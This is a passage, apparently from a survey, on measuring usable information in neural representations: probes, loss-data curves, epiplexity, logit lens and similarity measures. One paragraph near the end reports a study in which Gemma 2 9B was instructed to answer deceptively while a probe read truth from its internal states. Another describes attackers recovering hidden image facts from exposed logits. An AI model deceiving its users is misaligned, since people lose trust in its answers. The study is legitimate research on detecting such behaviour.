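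A decoder's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the information lost, so a researcher can use a decoder to bound the loss directly, as Santoso and colleagues do. McAllester and Stratos show that the sampling error of such an upper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as in the guarantee for V-information. If a decoder's cross-entropy never exceeds 20 bits on any example, 950,028 new, independent examples are enough to estimate its average to within 0.03 bits with 95% confidence. This method does not require knowing the entropy of the text. A high cross-entropy does not prove that information was lost, but a collision does, such as those that von Strauss found at 4 bits.

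## Should the limit be on labelled data or on computing time?

V-information is calculated using the best predictor in V for the observer's task, however many labelled examples or hours of computing it would take to find. Actual observers can run short of either. A researcher studying Marathi may have only 3,000 tagged words. An eavesdropper with an encrypted message may have plenty of old messages and their meanings, but too little time to break the code. Having more of one resource can't always make up for a shortage of the other, so a measure that limits examples can rank two representations differently from one that limits computing time.

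### The loss-data curve

Whitney and colleagues compare measures by placing them on the learning curve, which they call the loss-data curve. The curve's height at n, L(n), is a probe's average loss on new data after training on n labelled examples.

| Measure | Where it lies on the curve |
|---|---|
| Loss on new data | The height at n |
| Mutual information | H(T) minus the height that the curve approaches as n grows without limit, if the probe can learn the true probabilities |
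| V-information | The same difference for a probe restricted to V, if V can match the label frequencies and training finds its best predictor |
| Description length (online code) | The area under the curve from 0 to n |

Accuracy after training on n examples is also a measure at n, with accuracy in place of loss. Accuracy and description length both depend on n, which is often just the size of the dataset a researcher happens to have. Whitney and colleagues give an example showing that changing n can change which representation scores better. Their example allows inputs of any length and any error rate below one half. The version here uses a 100-bit input and an error rate of 10%.

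The input x is a string of 100 random bits. A secret string s picks out some of the positions, and the label is the parity of x at those positions, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a single bit, a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time.

With the noisy copy, an observer can do no better than repeat it with 90% confidence. Each label then costs

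−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

and this cost never falls, however many examples the observer sees.

With the raw input, the observer can work out s by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. Each labelled example gives one equation about s. If a new input is the xor of some earlier inputs, its label is the xor of their labels, so it takes no bits to encode. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, so the label takes 1 bit to encode, and the example gives a new independent equation. After 100 independent equations the observer knows s, so the labels take 100 bits to encode in total. With random inputs, getting 100 independent equations takes about 102 examples on average.

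| Examples | Accuracy: noisy copy | Accuracy: raw input | Code length: noisy copy | Code length: raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 90% | 100% | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| 500 | 90% | 100% | 234 bits | 100 bits |

The raw input gives higher accuracy from about 102 examples onwards, but a shorter description length only from about 213 (100/0.469 ≈ 213). The second threshold is later because description length still includes the 100 bits the observer used to learn s.

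Mutual information is 1 bit for the raw input and 0.531 bits for the noisy copy, regardless of n. Linear V-information doesn't depend on n either, but it ranks the noisy copy higher. If s picks out two or more positions, a logistic regression gains nothing from the raw input, for the same reason it gains nothing from representation B.

The 100 bits also depend on how much the learner can store. Gaussian elimination stores up to 100 equations of 100 bits each, or about 10,000 bits. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn parity if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the input length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites this result as evidence that limited resources change what a learner can learn.

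### A threshold in place of a sample size

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then measure what it takes to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. The surplus description length adds up the loss above the threshold:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where the sum runs over all n. It is the number of extra bits Alice uses by starting with an untrained probe instead of a finished predictor with loss ε.

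As long as more data never makes the probe worse, every term is zero once the curve has dropped to ε, so collecting further data changes neither measure. If the data run out before the curve reaches ε, the researcher can report only a lower bound. This is still useful because it shows that the task has not yet been solved, whereas accuracy and description length rank representations even when none has solved it.

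In the parity example, a threshold of 0.1 bits gives the raw input a sample complexity of 103 and a surplus of about 90 bits. The noisy copy never gets below 0.469 bits, so its sample complexity and surplus are both infinite. If the threshold is 0.5 bits, the noisy copy meets it from the start and has no surplus, while the raw input still needs about 100 examples and has a surplus of about 50 bits. The ranking no longer depends on n, but it does depend on ε. This is still an improvement, because ε describes what someone needs from a predictor, while n may only reflect how many labels they could get.

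Whitney and colleagues would set ε for a practical system from its design requirements. If an object detector has to be right in 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss on new data as ε. Any representation at least as good as the raw data can then reach the threshold, but ε depends on that model and the size of its training set. If ε is below the true conditional entropy, both measures are infinite for every representation.

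They also define a version without a chosen threshold, which subtracts the true conditional entropy, and describe it as bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell disagree, showing that this surplus equals the information that the data give an observer about the parameters of its own model. If the parameters are continuous, there are always more digits to learn, so the surplus grows without limit. In the last section's example, where a probe's excess loss after i examples was 100/i bits, going from 1,000 to 1,024,000 labels added 693 bits. Every further 1,024-fold increase would add another 693. With a threshold 0.01 bits above the final loss, the sum would stop growing after 10,000 examples. The surplus is finite without a threshold in some cases, such as parity, but for ordinary probes the threshold is necessary.

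Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on two tasks, with ε = 0.1 nats. In the first, probes recognised handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, or from the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo's layers. The small samples had 60 images for the first task and 461 words for the second, and the large ones had 31,936 images and 474,838 words. Losses and code lengths are in nats.

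| Representation | Loss: small | Code length: small | Loss: large | Code length: large | Surplus | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, photograph network | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Digits, pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Digits, autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | over 1,705 | over 31,936 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | over 40,883 | over 474,838 |
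| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

With 60 images, the autoencoder's code had the lowest loss and the shortest description length. With 31,936 images, it had the highest loss, but its description length was still slightly shorter than that of the pixels. For ELMo, description length ranked layer 0 first with 461 words and last with 474,838. The two threshold measures gave only lower bounds on the small samples, so they did not rank the representations before there was enough data.

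In the final column, layer 2 appears to need twice as many words as layer 1. That ratio is rough, because the largest sample was 474,838 words and layer 2 may have passed the threshold with fewer. Its loss at that sample size was 0.09, so a slightly stricter threshold might have left it with no figure.

### What an observer has learned so far

Pimentel and Cotterell keep the dependence on the number of examples and make it part of the definition. Their observer is a Bayesian agent. It begins with a family of possible predictors and a prior, a weight on each that expresses how plausible the agent finds it. After seeing a dataset d_N of N labelled examples, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average. Bayesian mutual information is

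I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

where H_θ(T | d_N) is the agent's average loss without the representation and H_θ(T | R, d_N) its average loss with it. The θ marks the agent's beliefs. Both averages use the true distribution, so they record how well the agent actually predicts and not how well it expects to. In terms of the loss-data curve, Bayesian mutual information is the gap at N between a curve for predicting from label frequencies and a curve for predicting from the representation.

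Suppose an agent learns about A or B in the two-bit example and knows that both labels are equally common. Its prior comes from the last section's codebook, which gives a single coordinate eight times the weight of xor. After the agent has seen three of the four possible cases, two functions still fit the data. With A, the correct function has eight times the weight of the other, so the agent gives the correct label a probability of 8/9 in the remaining case. With B, the two functions have equal weight, so the probability is 1/2. The Bayesian mutual information is then 0.96 bits for A and 0.75 bits for B. Once the agent has seen all four cases, the mutual information is 1 bit for both.

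Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a representation can mislead an agent with mistaken beliefs. Pimentel and Cotterell give the example of two independent, evenly distributed variables and an agent that believes they tend to match. With two classes, their agent starts out giving a match a probability of 2/3. Its average loss without the other variable is 1 bit. With it, the loss is

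−½ log₂ (2/3) − ½ log₂ (1/3) = 1.085 bits

so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The true mutual information is zero. If one took the averages over the agent's own beliefs instead of the truth, the agent would seem to gain 0.082 bits.

Such mistakes matter less as N grows. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions on the prior, Bayesian mutual information approaches V-information, where V contains every predictor that the prior gives some weight. If V includes the true distribution, the limit is mutual information.

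With this measure, Pimentel revises his earlier position that researchers should use the best available probe. He and Cotterell keep the theorem that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence, but treat it as a result about unlimited data, a setting in which they call probing "not fully sensible". They limit the data instead of the probe's size because limits on a probe's complexity seemed arbitrary to them.

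They measured learning curves for parts of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each task they ran 50 experiments, with datasets ranging from one example to the whole collection. The probes had up to two hidden layers. They could not compute the full weighted average for a neural network, so they used the single most probable setting of its weights.

In English, the information available from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, rose fastest, ahead of BERT and RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was roughly as informative as fastText. The part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off by the end in every language except Marathi, which has the least data. The curves for dependency labels were still rising, so BERT and its relatives could provide more information about those labels than can be measured with the available data.

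When data were scarce, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT all had negative Bayesian mutual information about English dependency labels, while fastText's was already positive. A negative value means the agent would have predicted better from label frequencies alone. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that an agent with a weak prior easily overfits a few examples when the vectors have many dimensions. Using one setting of the weights probably made this worse, because averaging over all settings would have given less confident predictions from so little data. The negative values therefore describe this agent, and a more cautious one might have avoided them. Likewise, BERT's negative gain over fastText in Turkish may accurately describe what those probes could do with 37,769 tagged words.

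### When examples are free and time is short

In the parity task, the limit is on labelled examples. Until the observer has enough of them, it can't predict the next label better than chance, even with unlimited computing. Once it has enough, Gaussian elimination solves the task in only about a million steps. Cryptography is the opposite case, where the limit is on computing time.

A one-way permutation is a one-to-one function f from n-bit strings to n-bit strings that is fast to compute but hard to invert. Any fast algorithm has only a negligible probability of inverting it on a random string. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time), and "negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

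*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, preprint, November 2026) compares a random string X with a scrambled version, f(X). Both hold the same n bits of information about X. An observer given one of them chooses what to store, then is told a random set of positions and has to predict the parity of X at those positions. With X, the observer can answer every such question correctly in a number of steps proportional to n. With f(X), assuming that one-way permutations exist and f is one of them, no polynomial-time observer can do more than negligibly better than guessing, even if it stores all of f(X).

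The proof shows that an observer that did better could undo f. If its predictions were always correct, it could predict the parity of each single position in turn and so read off all n bits of X. If it were right 90% of the time, it could find a given bit by predicting the parity of a random set of positions, then adding that bit's position to the set (or removing it, if it was already there) and predicting again. The xor of the two answers equals the bit whenever both are correct, which happens at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random sets would find it. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that a more elaborate version works for any advantage over guessing that is not negligible. Soltanalian combines the observer's storing and answering steps into one predictor and applies their theorem. Soltanalian discloses that language models helped to explore and draft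 the paper's proofs, but this one is a short reduction to an established result.

Labelled examples would not help this observer, because it can already make as many as it has time for. The function f is public, so the observer can pick random strings, scramble them and work out any parity. Whitney and colleagues suggest that mutual information may be the most appropriate measure when unlimited data are freely available. Data are freely available here, but mutual information treats X and f(X) as equal even though a polynomial-time observer can do almost nothing with f(X). The suggestion therefore also needs the condition that computing time is unlimited.

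The result rules out any general guarantee that information will be usable in a reasonable time whenever it is present and examples are plentiful. However, it concerns only what happens as n grows. A large enough table could store the inverse of f for strings of any fixed length, so the proposition does not establish how long a string must be before the scrambling is secure in practice. It is also not evidence that networks scramble their own contents in this way.

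### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

A researcher can choose a V that contains only fast predictors, and V-information will then give f(X) almost no value. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* objects that this limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. The best predictor in V may take an infeasible amount of training to find.

The paper, which appeared in January 2026, starts instead from the shortest two-part description of the data. Let X be the data and τ the time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to possible data within τ steps, P* is the one that minimises

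|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

epiplexity: S_τ(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_τ(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is how much structure an observer with a given time limit would use, and time-bounded entropy is how much still looks random to that observer. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines it. For an observer without time to search for the seed, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, because the observer can do no better than a very short program that gives each bit an even chance of being 0 or 1.

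Without the time limit, description length would not distinguish X from f(X). A short program can recover X by trying every string until it finds the one that f turns into f(X), so sending the parities takes few bits with either representation. If X has 100 bits, however, the search could take 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰. With a time limit that rules out such a search, each parity has almost a full bit of time-bounded entropy given f(X).

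Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. One method measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which is how Voita and Titov measured the description length of a probe. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to describe that data to someone who has the student. The area method is simpler, but its estimates are typically several times larger. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity. In both, the program rebuilds the network by repeating its training, so training time counts towards τ.

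In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update by the same simple rule. They used 64 cells and 48 steps, and compared three rules on datasets of 100 million tokens. The networks soon predicted the regular patterns of rule 15 almost perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. The networks could not predict the patterns of rule 30 at all, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero. Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable patterns, and for these time-bounded entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

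They also compared web text, chess games and small images, using at most 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. (The paper gives the size of each dataset as 5 billion tokens in one place and 1 billion in another.) The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was time-bounded entropy, such as exact pixel values. The images had the least epiplexity and the web text had the most. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves a model's performance on such a wide range of other tasks.

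Epiplexity was introduced for choosing training data, where a high value is desirable. Whitney and colleagues evaluate representations and want a low surplus description length, although the area method for estimating epiplexity computes nearly the same quantity. Using epiplexity to assess a representation therefore extends its original purpose. The epiplexity paper does define a conditional version for predicting one variable from another, which would give S_τ(T|R) and H_τ(T|R) for a label T and a representation R.

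Epiplexity alone would be a poor score for a representation, because it would be low both for X, where a short program predicts the parities perfectly, and for f(X), where no feasible program does better than guessing. The same happened with rules 15 and 30. Epiplexity can also fall when the observer gets more time. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with a small computing budget learned increasingly elaborate patterns. Above a certain budget, a network that applied the rule one step at a time did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly because that solution is simpler. The sum of the two quantities is a better guide. It is the description length of the labels under a time limit, and it never rises when the limit is relaxed.

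### Matching the limit to the question

If people have to label examples by hand for each new task, the number of labels is the natural limit. Training probes takes little time by comparison, and Whitney and colleagues' ELMo measurements took about an hour on one graphics processor. Whitney and colleagues accept that someone who will only ever have one fixed dataset can compare losses at that size. Someone choosing a representation for future tasks learns more from the sample complexity at a stated threshold, or from the whole curve of loss against dataset size if nobody can yet say what loss will be good enough.

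A limit on labels is a poor basis for claiming that a representation hides something, because an attacker might collect more labelled examples than the researcher did. A guarantee based on computing time would hold against an attacker with any feasible number of labels. But it would rest on an assumption like the existence of one-way permutations, and nobody has shown that ordinary adversarial training produces representations that secure.

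When a probe does badly, the loss-data curve can show whether it needs more examples. If the curve is still falling at the largest sample size, as the curves for dependency labels were, more examples would probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the representation may lack the information or the probe may be unable to use it. In the parity example, the curve for the noisy copy is flat at 0.469 bits because the copy lacks the remaining information about the label. The curve for a logistic regression on the raw input is flat at 1 bit, even though the input determines the label.

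## Whose ability to extract information should count?

A logistic regression gains nothing from representation B, while a network with two hidden units gains 1 bit. Two researchers could therefore correctly measure V-information in the same layer and report different amounts. This also happens with real models. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured how much the vectors of English sentences reveal about the sentences' grammatical structure. One kind of probe extracted 23 bits and a slightly more flexible kind extracted 28, while their estimate of the mutual information was 31.2 bits. Critics can say that such a figure measures the researcher's choice of observer as much as the layer.

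The usual reply is that mutual information depends on an observer too, since a researcher who reports 31.2 bits has chosen one with unlimited computing power. That is true, but there is only one unlimited observer, and what it can extract is an upper bound for every family that can match the label frequencies. There are infinitely many limited families, and none has a comparable status. Choosing the unlimited observer still needs a justification. The choice is well justified when the question is whether information is absent, but poorly justified when the question is what a particular system can do with a layer.

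Defenders add that others can criticise a limited observer once the researcher has stated it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call the need to choose V a "design freedom" rather than a disadvantage. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that a study's goals should determine how expressive its probes are, and that researchers should state those goals. But a stated choice can still be arbitrary, as it would be if a researcher tried ten families and published the most striking result. Critics need a reason to prefer one family to another, and the most convincing reason is that the family resembles something that will read the representation.

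### Linear probes and small networks

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio justified linear probes in this way in 2016. They argued that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer, which can only multiply its input vector by a matrix and turn the results into probabilities. A linear probe on the last hidden layer therefore has the same form as the final layer, which reads the same vector.

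The argument is weaker for earlier layers. The components of a transformer begin by multiplying a vector by a matrix, but some then apply a nonlinear function, so they could compute an xor that a linear probe would miss. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the many successes of linear probes do not explain why information should be linearly decodable in a nonlinear model, and looks for the explanation in constraints that the architecture imposes. A successful theory of this kind would also justify using linear observers in the middle of a network.

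*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) builds the model's own table of input vectors into a linear observer. This probe applies a trained linear map to a hidden vector and compares the result with every entry in the table to identify the token the vector came from. The probe did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. The injectivity theorem implies that the token remains recoverable at every depth in decoder-only models, so in those models the dip means that the token is less accessible to this probe.

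A small network is harder to justify as an observer. If a probe with ten hidden units and a probe with a thousand extract different amounts of information, usually nothing about the model gives a reason to prefer either. A network shaped like the model's own next block would be easier to defend, because it would show what that block could compute. The choice would then be based on the model, and the researcher could copy the block itself instead of using a generic probe.

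### The model's own later layers

Pimentel and colleagues made this a rule in 2022: to find out how much information a component could extract, a probe should look exactly like the component. They applied it to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that can look at several words at once. A head gives words i and j the score

(K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the words' vectors and K and Q are matrices that the head learned. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

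The probe has the same form and size as an attention head, with newly trained K and Q matrices. It treats each weight as a score for one word's dependence on another. The probability of a whole grammatical tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. In the best layers, this probe extracted 28.0 of the 31.2 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. The probe that extracted only 23 bits used the same matrix for K and Q, as some earlier probes in effect did. Real heads don't have this restriction, which is a reason to prefer the higher figure here.

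These figures measure what a head of this shape could extract. When the researchers replaced the trained probe with BERT's actual heads, none produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. Several heads might extract the trees together, but the experiment does not show that they do.

One could go further and fix all the weights, so that the observer is the rest of the model, unchanged. Running the remaining layers from layer 5 or from layer 20 produces the same output, so this observer cannot rank layers, just as mutual information cannot in an injective network. If the researcher may retrain the remaining layers, usable information can only stay level or fall with depth, since someone who can retrain everything after layer 5 can leave layer 6 unchanged and retrain only the layers after it. To find out when information becomes ready for output, researchers need an observer that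 skips the layers between the representation and the output.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used the logit lens, which sends a layer's vector straight to the model's output stage. The output stage normalises the vector h and multiplies it by the output matrix W. This gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

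q_lens = softmax(W · norm(h))

The researchers compared this with a linear probe trained on the same layer and with a null predictor that knows only how common each token is. Write L for a predictor's average loss, −ln of the probability it gives to the true next token. For layer ℓ,

decodable information: D(ℓ) = L_null − L_probe(ℓ)

used information: U(ℓ) = L_null − L_lens(ℓ)

gap: G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) = L_lens(ℓ) − L_probe(ℓ)

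D estimates linear V-information about the next token. U has the same form for an observer that has only the output matrix. Unlike the observers Xu and colleagues allow, this one cannot ignore the representation when using it makes predictions worse, so U can be negative.

Dai and colleagues studied how training on a text changes the way a model processes it internally. They used Tulu 2 7B, an open language model, and competition mathematics problems with written solutions. Before any further training, D was positive in the early layers and rose with depth until it levelled off. U began below zero and rose in later layers, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because the output matrix could be used to extract more of the information present.

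A large gap in an early layer is weak evidence that a model is failing to express something, because early layers arrange their coordinates differently from the output stage and later layers may convert them. A negative gap in the final layer, which the researchers expect, reflects the limits of the trained probe. The output matrix is itself a linear map applied to the normalised vector, so an ideal linear probe on that vector would do at least as well.

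Changes in the scores during training are easier to interpret. The researchers trained the model further, either by having it imitate the solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reconstructing them. Probes alone would have shown almost no change, since D changed by at most 0.10 nats in any layer, but U fell by as much as 0.83 nats in the later layers under reinforcement learning.

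The fall in U was also smaller for problems that had been in the training data. With one reinforcement-learning method, the difference at the final layer was 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 on another. There was no comparable difference in D. Imitation training changed both scores more for problems that had been in the training data. The test sets were small, with 32 or 64 problems per run.

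Using the model's own readout narrows the choice of observer, but the remaining choice still affects the result. Dai and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's vector with a linear map trained to bring the output close to the model's final prediction. With this lens, U was higher than D at every layer, so the gap was always negative. They rejected the tuned lens because the trained map does some of the computation that later layers do. That is a sound reason if the question is what a layer has made ready for output, but someone interested in what the model will eventually do with the layer might want that computation included.

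### Observers outside the model

For questions about privacy, the relevant observer is whoever receives the model's output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", requiring a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the logits for that word.

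The table gives results for LLaVA-7B. The first three columns show accuracy, averaged over classes, for the object in the question. The last column shows the average error in estimating how many other objects the picture contained.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 81% | 80% | 85% | 0.66 |
| Two logits traced through every layer with a tuned lens | 68% | 63% | 76% | 1.19 |
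| The same number of final logits | 79% | 71% | 77% | 1.17 |
| Only the 20 highest final logits for each answer | 56% | 60% | 71% | 1.50 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 52% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" reveal very little beyond the answer, apart from some information about how much noise the researchers added to the picture. A few dozen more logits reveal nearly as much about colour as the best hidden layer does. The question often named the colour, which makes some of this less worrying. But probes also recovered properties that the question had not mentioned, and they did so well from about half as many logits as the model has layers.

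Some commercial services expose the 20 highest logits, so the fourth row describes an observer that exists in practice. In that setting, probes did better than chance after as few as 100 queries. An attacker with a better method than a linear probe could recover more information.

A person who sees only the word "yes" or "no" gets at most 1 bit about the picture. For longer outputs, a human reader is hard to define as an observer, because nobody can write down the set of predictors a person can compute. Researchers can score people's predictions, but the scores will vary with the people and their training. People also need a tool to convert activations into something they can read, such as a list of likely tokens, so the observer is the person together with the tool.

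Someone who can retrain the model is a more powerful observer. Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the best expected performance it can attain from its current state with given training methods and a given budget. Two versions of the OLMo language model from different stages of training each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has reason to consider this observer, because anyone could train the model further after the release.

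### Comparing two representations

The choice of observer also matters when researchers ask whether two representations are alike. Almudévar and Ortega measure how well a restricted map can turn one into the other. For representations R₁ and R₂ of the same inputs,

S(R₁→R₂) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error in predicting R₂ from R₁) / Var(R₂)

where the maps come from a chosen family V. This is the share of R₂'s variance that R₁ explains, which is V-information for predictors with a fixed variance, rescaled to have a maximum of 1. The similarity of the pair is the lower of the scores in the two directions. Otherwise a representation that contained everything in another, and much more besides, would count as identical to it.

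A and B from the two-bit example make a simple test. They share the coordinate X2, and their other coordinates, X1 and X1 xor X2, have no linear relation to each other or to X2. After we subtract each coordinate's average, the similarity is as follows.

| Maps allowed | Similarity of A and B |
|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 0 |
| Rotations and reflections, with scaling | 0.25 |
| All linear maps | 0.5 |
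| Networks with three hidden units | 1 |

Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing a larger family of maps between representations never lowers their measured similarity. They then made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition networks. In every comparison, unrestricted linear maps gave the highest score, followed by rotations with scaling, then rotations alone. A claim that two networks represent images the same way is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says which differences to ignore.

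The framework also covers stitching, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a trained connecting map. The later layers are the observer. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the stitched network's extra loss, compared with the second network running normally, equals the usable information about the task that the second network's representation adds to the first's. This usable information is defined for a family made up of the second network's later layers, with or without a connecting map. If stitching does not raise the loss, the second representation adds no usable information for that family. Their experiments did not include transformers.

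### Extractable and used

A model can leave information unused even when its own components could extract it. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and her co-authors reported that probes could decode linguistic properties from models whose task did not require those properties. High probe accuracy on a property is therefore poor evidence that the model needs it.

In the same year, Yanai Elazar and his co-authors introduced a more direct test called amnesic probing. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, removed those directions from the representation, and measured how the model's performance changed. They found that how well a probe decodes a property does not necessarily reflect how much the model's task depends on it.

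This test still depends on the choice of observer, because the probe determines what the researcher removes. A researcher using a linear probe would find no direction in B that encodes X1, remove nothing, and see no change in behaviour, even if the next layer computed the xor and relied on the result. A researcher can also remove too much. Later work, including a 2025 study by Canby and co-authors, has stressed that an intervention should remove all of the property and leave unrelated information alone.

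In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that predicts whether a factual statement is true from the internal states of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the model's vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 11–14% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

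Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13–27% of the statements. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

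Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, which takes account of how active the feature was as well as its weight. Removing these features changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they chose features by weight alone. The probe did contain information about which features the model uses, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them.

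In other recent studies, a probe's accuracy did not show whether or where an intervention would work. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a linear probe that distinguished true from false premises in the language model Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy, but intervening with it did not control the falsehoods the model wrote. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full vectors of the model Chameleon-7B told two tasks apart perfectly in all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not show which layers to intervene on. A probe limited to one direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so it could not have singled out layer 5, where intervening along that direction had its largest effect.

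*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's output with the model's own yes-or-no answer on the same run, using pairs of questions that differ only in which of two things is said to cause the other. It then removes the direction in the model's representation that separates the pair, or swaps the two questions' values along it. The comparison alone can show that a probe recovers information missing from the answer, and the interventions test whether the direction contributes to the answer.

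The "used information" of Dai and colleagues, U, measures what the output matrix could read from a layer if the model stopped there, which is not use in this sense. To get causal evidence, they ran the original and the further-trained model side by side and swapped their internal vectors at one layer. On one set of problems, the extra effect of reinforcement learning on texts from the training data had not formed at layer 8 but was present by layer 20. On the other set, they could show only that it formed after layer 8.

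### Predicting the representation from properties

Correlated properties, such as a word and its part of speech, make probes harder to interpret. Conditional probing deals with this by giving the probe one of them as a baseline. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's internal vector from a list of candidate properties. They remove one property at a time, refit the regression and record the increase in the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

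contribution of a property = unexplained share without it − unexplained share with all properties

This is conditional V-information measured from the properties to the representation instead of the reverse, divided by the representation's variance. The properties' contributions are all on one scale, unlike decoding scores. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but those figures don't show which property shapes the vectors more. With the encoding probe, removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did, so speaker identity contributed less even though it was easier to decode.

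The contrast was sharper after the researchers trained the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance the regression could explain, and features for speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from those layers.

To separate the effects of grammar and words, Shen and colleagues combined fastText vectors with grammatical features such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's tree. Removing the grammatical features made the prediction worse even with the word vectors present, both for BERT and two versions of wav2vec2. Removing the word vectors made it worse still. Words therefore cannot account for all the grammatical information in the models' vectors, at least as far as fastText captures what a word contributes.

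The method has its own arbitrary choices. If two properties carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the researchers also removed them together. A property with a long, detailed list of features has an advantage over one with a short list. Explained variance also depends on scale, so multiplying one coordinate of the vector by ten would make whatever it encodes look more important. Yet a model can rely heavily on a direction in which its vectors hardly vary. Shen and colleagues note that the method is observational and cannot establish what role a property has in the model's computation.

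### Which claims need an intervention

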